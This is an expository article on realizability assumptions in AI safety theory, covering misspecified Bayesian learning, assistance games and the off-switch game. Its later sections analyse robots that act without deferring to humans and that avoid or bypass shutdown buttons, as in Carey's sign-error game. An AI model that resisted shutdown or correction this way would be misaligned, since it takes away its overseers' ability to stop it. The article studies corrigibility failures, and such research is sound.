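# Correct-model assumptions in AI safety theory: assistance games, causal incentive analysis and agent foundations

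## What it means for the truth to lie inside a model

In several mathematical theories of AI safety, many theorems about how an AI system will behave depend on a correct-model assumption, which is that the truth about something that matters is one of the possibilities the model allows. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose goals it does not know. The standard results assume that the human's real goals are among those the robot considers possible, and that the robot knows how people with given goals act. Causal incentive analysis uses a graph of which variables influence which. If the graph is right, a researcher can use it to work out which variables an AI system would gain by influencing. Agent foundations is the study of what rational agency is, and part of that field starts from the case where the correct-model assumption fails. The main example is infra-Bayesianism, a theory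 that grew out of a research agenda by Vanessa Kosoy.

The assumption has an exact form, which comes from Bayesian statistics and from learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from data succeeds.

### Priors, hypothesis classes and regret

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how its observations come about, the hypothesis class, and gives each hypothesis a probability. These starting probabilities are the prior. Every hypothesis h in turn gives a probability to each possible piece of evidence e. When e arrives, the learner updates by Bayes' rule:

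P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

After the learner observes evidence e, hypotheses that gave e a high probability become more probable and the others become less probable. The resulting probabilities, called the posterior, become the prior for the next observation. To make a forecast, the learner averages the forecasts of all its hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. Because updating only multiplies probabilities, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence, which is bad if the hypothesis is true, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

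No learner can cope with all possible data. Leike repeats a short argument for this. For any predictor of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence by always choosing the next symbol to be the one to which the predictor assigns a lower probability. The predictor then has at least an even chance of error at every step, while somebody who knew how the sequence was built would make no errors. A learner therefore needs some assumption about the data, and choosing a hypothesis class is one way to make it.

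A system that acts is usually judged by its regret, which is how much worse its policy (its rule for choosing actions) does than the best policy for the same environment. An agent learns a class of environments if its regret becomes negligible in every one of them as it gives more and more weight to the distant future. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* proves that if a countable class is learnable at all, a Bayesian agent learns it, as long as its prior gives every environment in the class nonzero probability. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an unlearnable class of two environments. In one of them, a certain first move leads to permanent bliss and any other to permanent misery, and in the other it is the reverse. No policy has low regret in both, because the agent has to make an irrevocable first move before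 it has learned anything.

Realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true hypothesis and that the prior gives it nonzero probability. Such a prior has a "grain of truth". In game theory, the phrase refers to the other players' actual strategies. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that the property is technically demanding in that setting, whereas elsewhere theorists mostly assume it for convenience. Misspecification means that no hypothesis in the class is true. It is the normal case for an agent in the physical world, because the agent is part of that world and smaller than it.

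### Identifiability and tractability

Realizability does not guarantee that data can single out the truth. That also requires identifiability. In the parametric case, Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, call a parameter identifiable, roughly, if different values of it always produce different distributions of data. Suppose a scale shows the weight of a parcel plus a constant error, and the learner knows neither. A 5 kg parcel on an exact scale gives the same readings as a 4 kg parcel on a scale that adds 1 kg. Even if the class contains the true weight and error, the learner cannot determine them by repeating the weighing.

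A model's parameters can also be identifiable when the truth lies outside the model. In the class of all coins with a fixed bias, each bias has its own long-run frequency of heads, so the bias is identifiable, but the class does not include a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. Identifiability results also usually assume infinite data. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) proposes a more practical test for causal questions, in which a question counts as identifiable if a search procedure finds an estimator that comes within a set error on a finite sample.

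Even if a learner's class contains the truth and it has enough data to find it, the learner may be unable to carry out the necessary computation. Exact inference in Bayesian networks, a common way of representing large probability distributions, is NP-hard, meaning that nobody expects a fast general method. Approximate inference is NP-hard too; *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) collects these results. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows that choosing the Bayes-optimal action is intractable whenever no single action is best in every state. These results limit how useful realizability is in practice, but it remains an assumption, and a faster computer would not fix a class that leaves out the truth.

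### A coin and three sequences

Suppose a learner watches an endless series of coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. Bayesian updating then gives Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of heads on the next flip, after n flips with k heads, is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The introductory essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies the rule to three sequences.

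If the coin really has a fixed bias, say 0.7, the estimate converges to 0.7 by the law of large numbers.

If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2. The class is misspecified, and 1/2 is its best description of the sequence. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. The learner would put a fair price on a bet about the total number of heads in the next thousand flips, but it could lose every bet on an individual flip to someone who had noticed the pattern.

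The third sequence consists of runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The estimate is 2/3 after the first head, 2/5 after the two tails, 2/3 after the four heads, 6/17 (about 0.35) after the eight tails, and 2/3 after the next sixteen heads. It keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and it is most wrong when a new run starts. After the eight tails, the learner gives heads a probability of 0.35, but the next sixteen flips are all heads. The estimate takes five of them to return to 1/2. Because the runs double in length, the stretches of error do too.

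### What a Bayesian keeps without realizability

One guarantee survives all of this. Log-loss scores a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, so that confident mistakes cost a great deal. Write π(h) for the prior probability of h, and h(x) for the probability that h gives to the whole sequence of observations x. The Bayesian's own probability for x is the sum of π(h) · h(x) over all hypotheses, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms, as *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) does in a short derivation, gives

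log-loss of the Bayesian ≤ log-loss of h − log π(h)

for every h in the class. A hypothesis with a prior of 1/1024 costs the learner at most ten bits more than that hypothesis itself would have lost, in total, however long the sequence. Nothing in the derivation depends on where the data come from. Demski and Garrabrant accordingly describe the hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the learner's trust in each. Work on prediction with expert advice takes the same view: the setting of *Soft-Bayes* (2019) allows for data that an adversary has chosen.

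However, the guarantee is relative to the class and covers only forecasts. In the coin example no single bias has positive prior probability, so the bound is slightly different. After n flips, the learner's loss exceeds that of the best bias by at most log(n + 1). This holds for any sequence, including the doubling runs. After 63 flips Laplace's rule has lost about 60.6 bits, while a forecaster who said 1/2 every time would have lost 63. The learner is doing well by this measure, but it will lean the wrong way for the first 21 flips of the next run, which has 64 flips.

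Demski and Garrabrant list what may still go wrong when predictive loss is bounded. The posterior may oscillate forever. Probabilities may be uncalibrated, so that events to which the learner gives 70 per cent do not happen 70 per cent of the time. Estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad. The learner may also be wrong about what causes what, and about latent variables, the quantities it never observes directly. For example, if the learner assumes that the scale is exact, but the scale adds 1 kg, the learner will predict every reading correctly and become certain of the wrong weight.

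### Merging of opinions, and what replaces it

The central result for a learner with a grain of truth is the merging-of-opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It requires absolute continuity, meaning that any event to which the learner gives probability zero must also have true probability zero. A grain of truth is enough to guarantee this. Then, with probability one, the largest gap between the learner's probability and the true probability, over all events including those about the infinite future, shrinks to zero. Leike applies the theorem to an old puzzle of induction, showing that if all ravens are black, a learner with a grain of truth becomes ever more certain that they are, although it has only ever seen finitely many. The condition is hard to weaken, since absolute continuity is also "(essentially) necessary for merging", according to *Merging and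 testing opinions* (2014).

Laplace's learner has every bias in its class, but it spreads its prior so thinly that each exact bias has probability zero. If a coin's bias is exactly 0.7, the long-run frequency of heads is certain to be 0.7, yet the learner gives that event probability zero after any number of flips. Full merging therefore fails. Leike explains that weak merging still holds, meaning that forecasts of the next flip, or of the next ten, converge to the truth, which is enough for most purposes in machine learning.

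Even with full merging, an agent's forecasts are only guaranteed to become accurate about what happens under the policy it actually follows. The agent can stay wrong indefinitely about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Without a grain of truth, the posterior still goes somewhere in many cases, and Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where. The answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a distribution Q is from the true distribution P:

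KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

This is the average extra log-loss per observation from forecasting with Q when P is the truth. For independent draws from a fixed distribution, and under some technical conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses in the class with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger classes and found how fast the posterior concentrates.

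When several hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, the posterior may not converge, as Berk showed with an example. In a simple case, a learner observes flips of a fair coin but considers only 1/3 and 2/3 as the probability of heads, which are equally far from the truth. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. As the flips continue, the lead of heads over tails swings without limit in both directions, so the learner keeps switching between being almost sure of one hypothesis and almost sure of the other.

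### The closest hypothesis may be the dangerous one

Berk's theorem implies that a misspecified learner ends up with the best approximation available, but only as measured by log-loss. For example, a learner might have two hypotheses, both false, about a world with three outcomes, X, Y and C, where C is a rare catastrophe. An act gains 1 every time and loses 1,000 whenever C occurs, so its expected value is 1 minus 1,000 times the probability of C.

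| | X | Y | C | Divergence from the truth | Worth of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 | −9 |
| H1 | 0.70 | 0.2999 | 0.0001 | 0.036 | +0.9 |
| H2 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.342 | −9 |

H1 is almost exactly right about the common outcomes but gives the catastrophe, C, a probability a hundred times too low, while H2 is exactly right about C and badly wrong about the common outcomes. The divergence weights each error by how often the outcome occurs, regardless of how harmful it is. The posterior therefore quickly concentrates on H1. Starting from even odds, a typical hundred observations favour H1 by a factor of about 18 trillion, even though C occurs once among them on average. The learner then takes the act, expecting to gain 0.9 each time, but loses 9 on average, and more data only make it more confident. Making C more harmful can make the error in the act's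 estimated value arbitrarily large.

If the class had included the true hypothesis, even with a prior probability one-millionth of H1's, the evidence would have offset that disadvantage after about 380 observations on average. An agent that judged each act by the hypothesis least favourable to it would have refused from the start. Infra-Bayesianism does something similar with sets of distributions, called credal sets.

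Misspecification can also be harmless. Leike gives the example of a learner that believes a coin lands heads a quarter of the time, when the true figure is a third. The learner's beliefs never become true, but if its task is to guess each flip, it will always guess tails, as would someone who knew the bias, so its regret is zero. Whether a hypothesis is safe to act on depends on whether its errors affect the decision, and its distance from the truth does not determine that.

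Bayesian updating is not always the best response to a wrong hypothesis class either. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) studies a learner that moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian posterior, in steps that shrink over time. The paper proves that this learner's forecasts converge to the closest mixture of its hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian's converge to the closest single hypothesis. In the paper's example, diet affects both sleep and health, but the learner wrongly assumes that diet and sleep are independent. The slower learner reaches the true distribution, which the Bayesian never does, because mixtures of independent distributions can reproduce the correlation.

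In the three-outcome world, the slower learner would put about a tenth of its weight on H2 and estimate the probability of C at 0.0011. At that estimate the act is worth −0.09, so the learner would refuse it. The refusal is more luck than safety, because the estimate is still nine times too low. If the catastrophe were worth −900 instead of −1,000, the learner would accept an act whose true worth is −8.

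### Agnostic learning

A different branch of learning theory gave up realizability decades ago and changed the goal instead. In the standard model of supervised learning, which goes by the name of PAC (probably approximately correct), a learner sees labelled examples and must predict the labels of new ones from the same source. In the realizable version some hypothesis in the class labels everything correctly, and the learner must get its expected loss below a small ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The agnostic version assumes nothing about how the data relate to the class. As Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, puts it, this setting "shifts the goalposts": with L for expected loss, f for the learner's predictor and H for the class, the requirement becomes

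L(f) − min L(h) ≤ ε, with the minimum over all h in H,

again with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner has to do almost as well as the best hypothesis in the class, however good or bad that is.

This resembles the log-loss bound in that both compare the learner with its own class, but an agnostic learner can use the loss that matters for the decision. Suppose its class consists of two policies, taking the act and refusing it, its loss is the money lost, and it sees the outcome whether or not it acts. It then doesn't need a probability for C. It averages the payoffs in its data, and a single C among 500 draws makes the average for the act negative. The chance that 500 draws contain no C is below one in a hundred, so the learner almost always refuses, even though its class contains no true hypothesis about the world.

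The benchmark can be poor. If the labels are fair coin flips, no predictor is right more than half the time, and Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) use this case in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* to explain why success has to be relative. For rich enough classes, even the realizable task is intractable under standard cryptographic conjectures. A more serious problem for AI safety is that the guarantee assumes examples from one fixed source, while an agent's actions change what it encounters next. The learner that refused the act had 500 draws to learn from, which it would not get if there were no recovery from C.

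## Assistance games and why an uncertain robot accepts being switched off

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the standard version of the assistance game, also called CIRL. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. IRL alone has two drawbacks for making a robot helpful. A robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself rather than for the person. IRL also assumes that the person just does the task, but someone who wanted a robot to make the coffee would stop to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. In CIRL, the human and the robot play a game together, and the robot's reward is whatever the human's reward is.

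### The parts of the game

The definition has six parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, with a standing for the pair of actions they take at one step;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after every state and pair of actions;
- a set Θ of reward parameters, with a reward function R(s, a; θ) that pays both players the same;
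- a prior P₀ over the first state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. The human and the robot both know P₀, but only the human sees θ, which never changes. At each step, they both see the state, act, receive the same reward and see each other's action. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

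θ can be any information that settles what the human wants. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a coding task in which θ is a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

In an example from the CIRL paper, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start and that the true value is 0.52. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5, use the average of the remaining range, 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, these are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that the human has no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses 0.04 on the human's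 items and gains 3.2 on the robot's, so the shared reward alone makes teaching worthwhile.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally while tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ. This still takes a lot of computation, and according to *AssistanceZero*, earlier studies worked with about ten possible values of θ or fewer.

### What the definition takes as correct

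The robot is uncertain about θ but not about the form of the reward function R. If people care about something that R ignores, no value of θ makes R correct. Assistance games also assume that the human has a utility function, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the robot is uncertain only about which one. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there is no true utility function for the robot to find.

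The set Θ must contain the human's true θ. This always holds in the game, because the game draws θ from Θ, but it is an assumption when someone uses the game to model a real person.

The prior must also be correct, and both players must know it. This is a stronger requirement than a grain of truth, which only requires the prior to give the true θ some positive probability. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) does not need a correct prior. The human and the assistant play many rounds, each with its own θ, and an adversary may choose the whole sequence of θs before the first round. The paper measures success by a form of regret. It still assumes that the set Θ and the reward function are given and correct.

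The robot also needs a model of the human, because to learn from an action by Bayes' rule it must know how probable that action is under each θ. In an optimal pair of policies this model is correct by definition, since the two policies form a single plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this assumes perfect coordination before the human sees θ, and that a real robot would also be uncertain about the human's strategy. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve the game that also doesn't require the human to be rational, but to allow for human mistakes the robot still has to know which ones people make.

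The robot's model of the human can matter even when the other three assumptions hold. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human will place the third and the robot the fourth. The human wants both remaining blocks at the side, but the robot believes the human is three times as likely to want one at the side and one on top. The robot also assumes that the human acts as though alone and picks at random between equally good moves.

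If the human places a block at the side, the robot's probability for the true goal rises only from 0.25 to 0.4, because a human with the other goal would also make that move half the time. The robot then puts its own block on top, which completes the wrong shape. If the human starts on top, the robot becomes certain of the wrong goal and completes the same wrong shape. The human cannot prevent this if the robot initially gives the wrong goal a probability above two-thirds. A robot that expects the human to choose moves as signals reads a block at the side as a request for the first shape and a block on top as a request for the second, so the human can get either.

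### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to show how uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason.

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human either to allow it, which yields U, or to switch the robot off, which yields 0.

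A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring yields whichever is larger, U or 0. That is never less than U and never less than 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the average of U, and at least 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, deferring is strictly better. Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

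| | If U = +10 | If U = −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If the human pressed the switch at random, deferring would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never better than both of the other options. A robot that believes the decision is unrelated to U therefore gains nothing by leaving the switch working.

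A robot that is already certain of U has nothing to learn from a rational human, so deferring is only as good as its best alternative. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that such a robot never defers, even to a rational human, if communicating reduces its payoff at all. If the human sometimes errs, the robot prefers not to defer even when communicating doesn't reduce its payoff.

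### Whose expectations the theorem uses

The expectations in the inequality are the robot's own. Suppose the robot believes U is +10 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, but U is actually −20, a value its hypothesis class leaves out. This mistake is harmless if the human never errs and the robot knows this. The robot then prefers deferring to acting as long as it gives some probability to U being negative. Here it values deferring at 9.90 and acting at 9.89, so it defers, and the human switches it off.

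This changes if the human errs 5 per cent of the time. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of deferring for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. It is

P(U ≥ 0) · (1 − e₁) · E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) · e₂ · E[U | U < 0]

where e₁ is the chance that the human stops a good action and e₂ the chance that the human allows a bad one. With the robot's numbers this comes to 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 1, or about 9.40. Acting is still worth 9.89 in the robot's estimation, so it acts, and the human loses 20. Had it deferred, the average loss would have been 1. For this robot to defer, the human's error rate would have to be below about one in a thousand.

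Adding the truth to the robot's hypothesis class is not enough to fix this. If the robot replaces −1 with −20 and keeps the probability at 0.01, it values acting at 9.70 and deferring at about 9.40, so it still acts. It would defer only if it gave −20 a probability above about 0.026. Over a long series of observations, evidence can make up for a low prior, but the off-switch game has a single decision. The result therefore requires more than realizability, because the robot's uncertainty must also be about the right size. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists calibrated uncertainty as a condition for deference, along with a sufficiently rational human.

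For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the advantage of deferring over the best alternative as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, so E[π′(U)] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it independently of U. The robot has more reason to defer when it is very uncertain about U and the human responds strongly to U, and less reason when the action's expected gain or loss is large.

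Sometimes the robot ought not to defer. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The car is confident about what to do and expects its passenger to choose badly. As far as it can tell, the robot that is about to lose the human 20 is in the same position. The two cases differ in whether the confidence is justified, and the robot cannot determine that by calculating with the same beliefs that made it confident.

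Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that in their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. They left misspecification to later work. Ryan Carey has since studied robots with faulty reward models, as have Smitha Milli and her colleagues.

### Neth's objections

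In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that a robot may fail to defer even if its beliefs about the human are reasonable, one reason being that it may not value information. The off-switch theorem resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation. Good's proof requires that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule.

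Designers might have reasons to build something else. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse information because the evidence could mislead it. An agent with imprecise probabilities, represented by a credal set, may also refuse it. Even an ordinary expected utility maximiser may be uncertain whether it will update correctly, since exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth explains that if an agent has any such uncertainty, however small, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information. This rules out a guarantee that the agent will always accept free information, but it does not show that the agent should often refuse it in off-switch decisions.

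Neth's other objection concerns misleading signals and doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Stuart Russell's original version of the example, Rob treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely for how much the booking is worth to Alice. Booking then has an expected value of 10, and asking her first has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 and 40.5, so a more confident Rob still asks but gains little by doing so.

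Now suppose Alice's answer is the opposite of her real preference with probability ε. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. For any error rate above zero, Rob stops asking at some level of confidence.

In this example, with ε at 2 per cent, letting Alice decide is worth about 39.7. If Rob hears her answer and then makes the decision, the value is 40, the same as booking outright, because Rob would book whatever she said. Good's theorem covers listening to Alice, but an off switch is only useful if the robot also does what she decides.

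In the hotel example, booking without asking is the better policy for Alice on average even when Rob has the right prior and the right value of ε, so the example does not depend on misspecification. Neth accepts this, but points out that the same calculation can be disastrous with a strange prior. Such a prior might make Rob confident about a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and he would carry it out without asking. The off-switch game was attractive because it did not require designers to write down the right reward function. If signals can mislead, designers need the right prior over reward functions instead, which is presumably just as hard to write down.

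Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI will be beneficial, because strong assumptions give interesting theorems that may not apply to real systems, while weak assumptions apply widely but prove little. The numbers above support this view for a guarantee that covers every prior, but they don't rule out a weaker result about robots with reasonable priors and people who seldom err. Neth also allows that assumptions of intermediate strength may exist.

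### When the human and the robot see different things

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The human and the robot each receive a private observation of the state, and the robot then chooses whether to act, wait for the human or switch itself off.

Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The robot has a piece of code that is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

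| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. The human's best policy is then to allow it on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the human can keep the same policy and the average rises to 7/4. The robot can run legacy code freely because running it on the wrong system loses only 1, and the human's veto then applies only to modern code, which can crash the computer. This is the best possible pair of policies, and under it the robot bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

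Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without lowering the expected payoff if its observation adds nothing to what the human already sees. Between that case and the opposite one, in which the human's observation adds nothing to the robot's, more information has no consistent effect on how often the robot defers. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a human who sees only the first digit does best with a robot that always waits, for an average payoff of 1. If the human can see the full version number, the best average rises to 4/3, but the robot now runs one of the two types of code without asking. Better communication can also reduce deference, and in some games one extra message turns a robot that always waits into one that almost never does.

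Garber and colleagues argue that these policies can be bad even though they give the human the highest average payoff, because a payoff function may not capture everything people want.

Both players still know the true structure of the game and share a prior over states, the human is rational, and asking carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues leave the case where the players have different priors to future work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on the same game but gives the robot a small set of specified utilities rather than relying on its uncertainty to make it defer. The paper proves that, in an adapted one-step version of the game, these utilities suffice for corrigibility, which roughly means that the robot lets people correct it or shut it down.

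### A robot that learns before it decides

The off-switch game takes the robot's belief about U as given. Benavoli and colleagues add a stage in which the robot forms that belief from data. The human sends comparisons, such as a preference for one risotto recipe over another, and the robot uses them to estimate a utility function. It then decides whether to try a new recipe, stay with the old one or defer to the human. The human makes random errors, both in the comparisons and in deciding whether to stop the robot.

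They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, and tried four ways for the robot to compute its beliefs. A robot that kept only the most probable utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. With each of the three methods that represented uncertainty, the robot deferred in some cases. Two of these methods were approximations, but results differed little among the three, so approximate inference reduced deference much less than ignoring uncertainty did.

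This robot has to learn the human's preferences, but its prior over utility functions and its estimate of the size of the human's errors are correct and common knowledge. Benavoli and colleagues call a commonly known prior unlikely in real applications, and ask whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring. Such a prior would make the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who could make the robot more or less uncertain than the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer, but it was most useful to its customers when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. The loss from adding more uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from.

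## What happens when the robot's reward model leaves out the truth

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot has the right reward function and is missing only the value of θ. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) added one programming error to that function and worked out how useful a shutdown button would then be.

### A sign error

In Carey's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Before each move, the human recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow the advice. The robot assumes that the human recommends the best action more than 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random.

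The robot has the correct reward function with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot values the risky path at 2 + 52θ. The robot does not consider that its reward function could be wrong.

Under the faulty robot's reward model, the risky path is worth either 2 or 54, depending on θ. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes that path whatever probability it assigns to θ being 1. The human's advice can change this probability but not the robot's choice. If the human recommends the safe path, the robot has to treat the advice as a random mistake, because no value of θ would make it good advice under the robot's reward function.

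The error does harm only when θ is 1. There is a 5 per cent chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative however the human plays, and at best it is −1.05.

Carey then adds a shutdown button partway along the risky path. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the button too. The button works if the designers hard-code the robot to always shut down on command. The human can then recommend the safe path every time and press the button if the robot takes the risky one. A correct robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an expected value of 0.9. If the human does this only when θ is 1, and recommends the risky path when θ is 0, the expected value rises to 1.45.

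However, this works only while the robot cannot avoid the button. In the next version of the game, another route reaches the end of the risky path without passing the button. The faulty robot takes this route because the human might press the button by accident. That risk is tiny but enough to decide the robot's choice, and the expected loss is again 2.5.

Carey tries two repairs. The first rewards the robot for shutting down. With a reward of 100, both faulty and correct robots shut down, and the human gets nothing from either. The second, Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference, sets the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's simple version, a robot that would lose 0.01 by bypassing the button leaves it alone, so the human can stop it. But the robot bypasses the button if it would gain 0.01 by doing so, perhaps because it can use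 the button's parts for something else.

### Obeying orders and inferring what is behind them

Carey's game is a case where relying on a theorem from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) fails. They consider a robot that receives an order at every step from a human who sometimes gives bad ones. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, where θ is the set of weights the human gives them. The robot can obey every order, or it can infer θ from the orders so far and do what seems best.

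The theorem is that a robot acting on its posterior mean for θ never does worse, in expectation, than one that always obeys. Because the reward is linear in θ, an action's expected reward is its reward at the posterior mean. The robot picks the action with the highest expected reward, and obeying is always one of its options. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot obeys every order. Otherwise it does strictly better than an obedient robot, and as it learns θ it ends up following orders only when they are optimal. A more erratic human makes more mistakes for the robot to correct, so the eventual gain is larger, but the robot takes longer to reach it because each order carries less information.

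As Carey points out, the theorem requires the robot to have the correct posterior. A robot with a sign error has the wrong one, and more data will not correct it.

Milli and colleagues also prove a result that explains what goes wrong. A robot that infers θ can follow an order only if some θ in its set would make that order the best choice. Suppose there are two features, and the robot's three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. Unless the two weights sum to zero, one of the outer actions beats the middle one, so the robot will not follow an order to take the middle one, even if the human has a good reason that neither feature records. The order to shut down is of this kind for Carey's faulty robot.

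### Too few features, too many, and the wrong amount of noise

Milli and colleagues ran simulations to test how much a wrong set of features matters. They used 10 actions and 10 features, and drew the features and the human's weights at random. The robot estimated θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that made the orders so far most probable, with no prior.

A robot whose reward model lacked some of the features obeyed less often than it would have with the true model, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often. It still did better than the robot that always obeyed, and its advantage converged to the maximum. Only the model with missing features is misspecified, since the other can give the extra features a weight of zero. Extra features also give a robot more ways to make sense of an order, which probably explains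 why it obeyed more. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

The robot can also be wrong about how rational the human is. In the paper's model, the human gives an order with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of the ordered action. The human nearly always gives the best order when β is near 0, and the orders become closer to random as β grows. The maximum-likelihood robot acts the same way whatever β it assumes. The probabilities of the orders depend only on the ratio θ/β, so a wrong β multiplies all the estimated weights θ by the same factor and does not change the ranking of actions.

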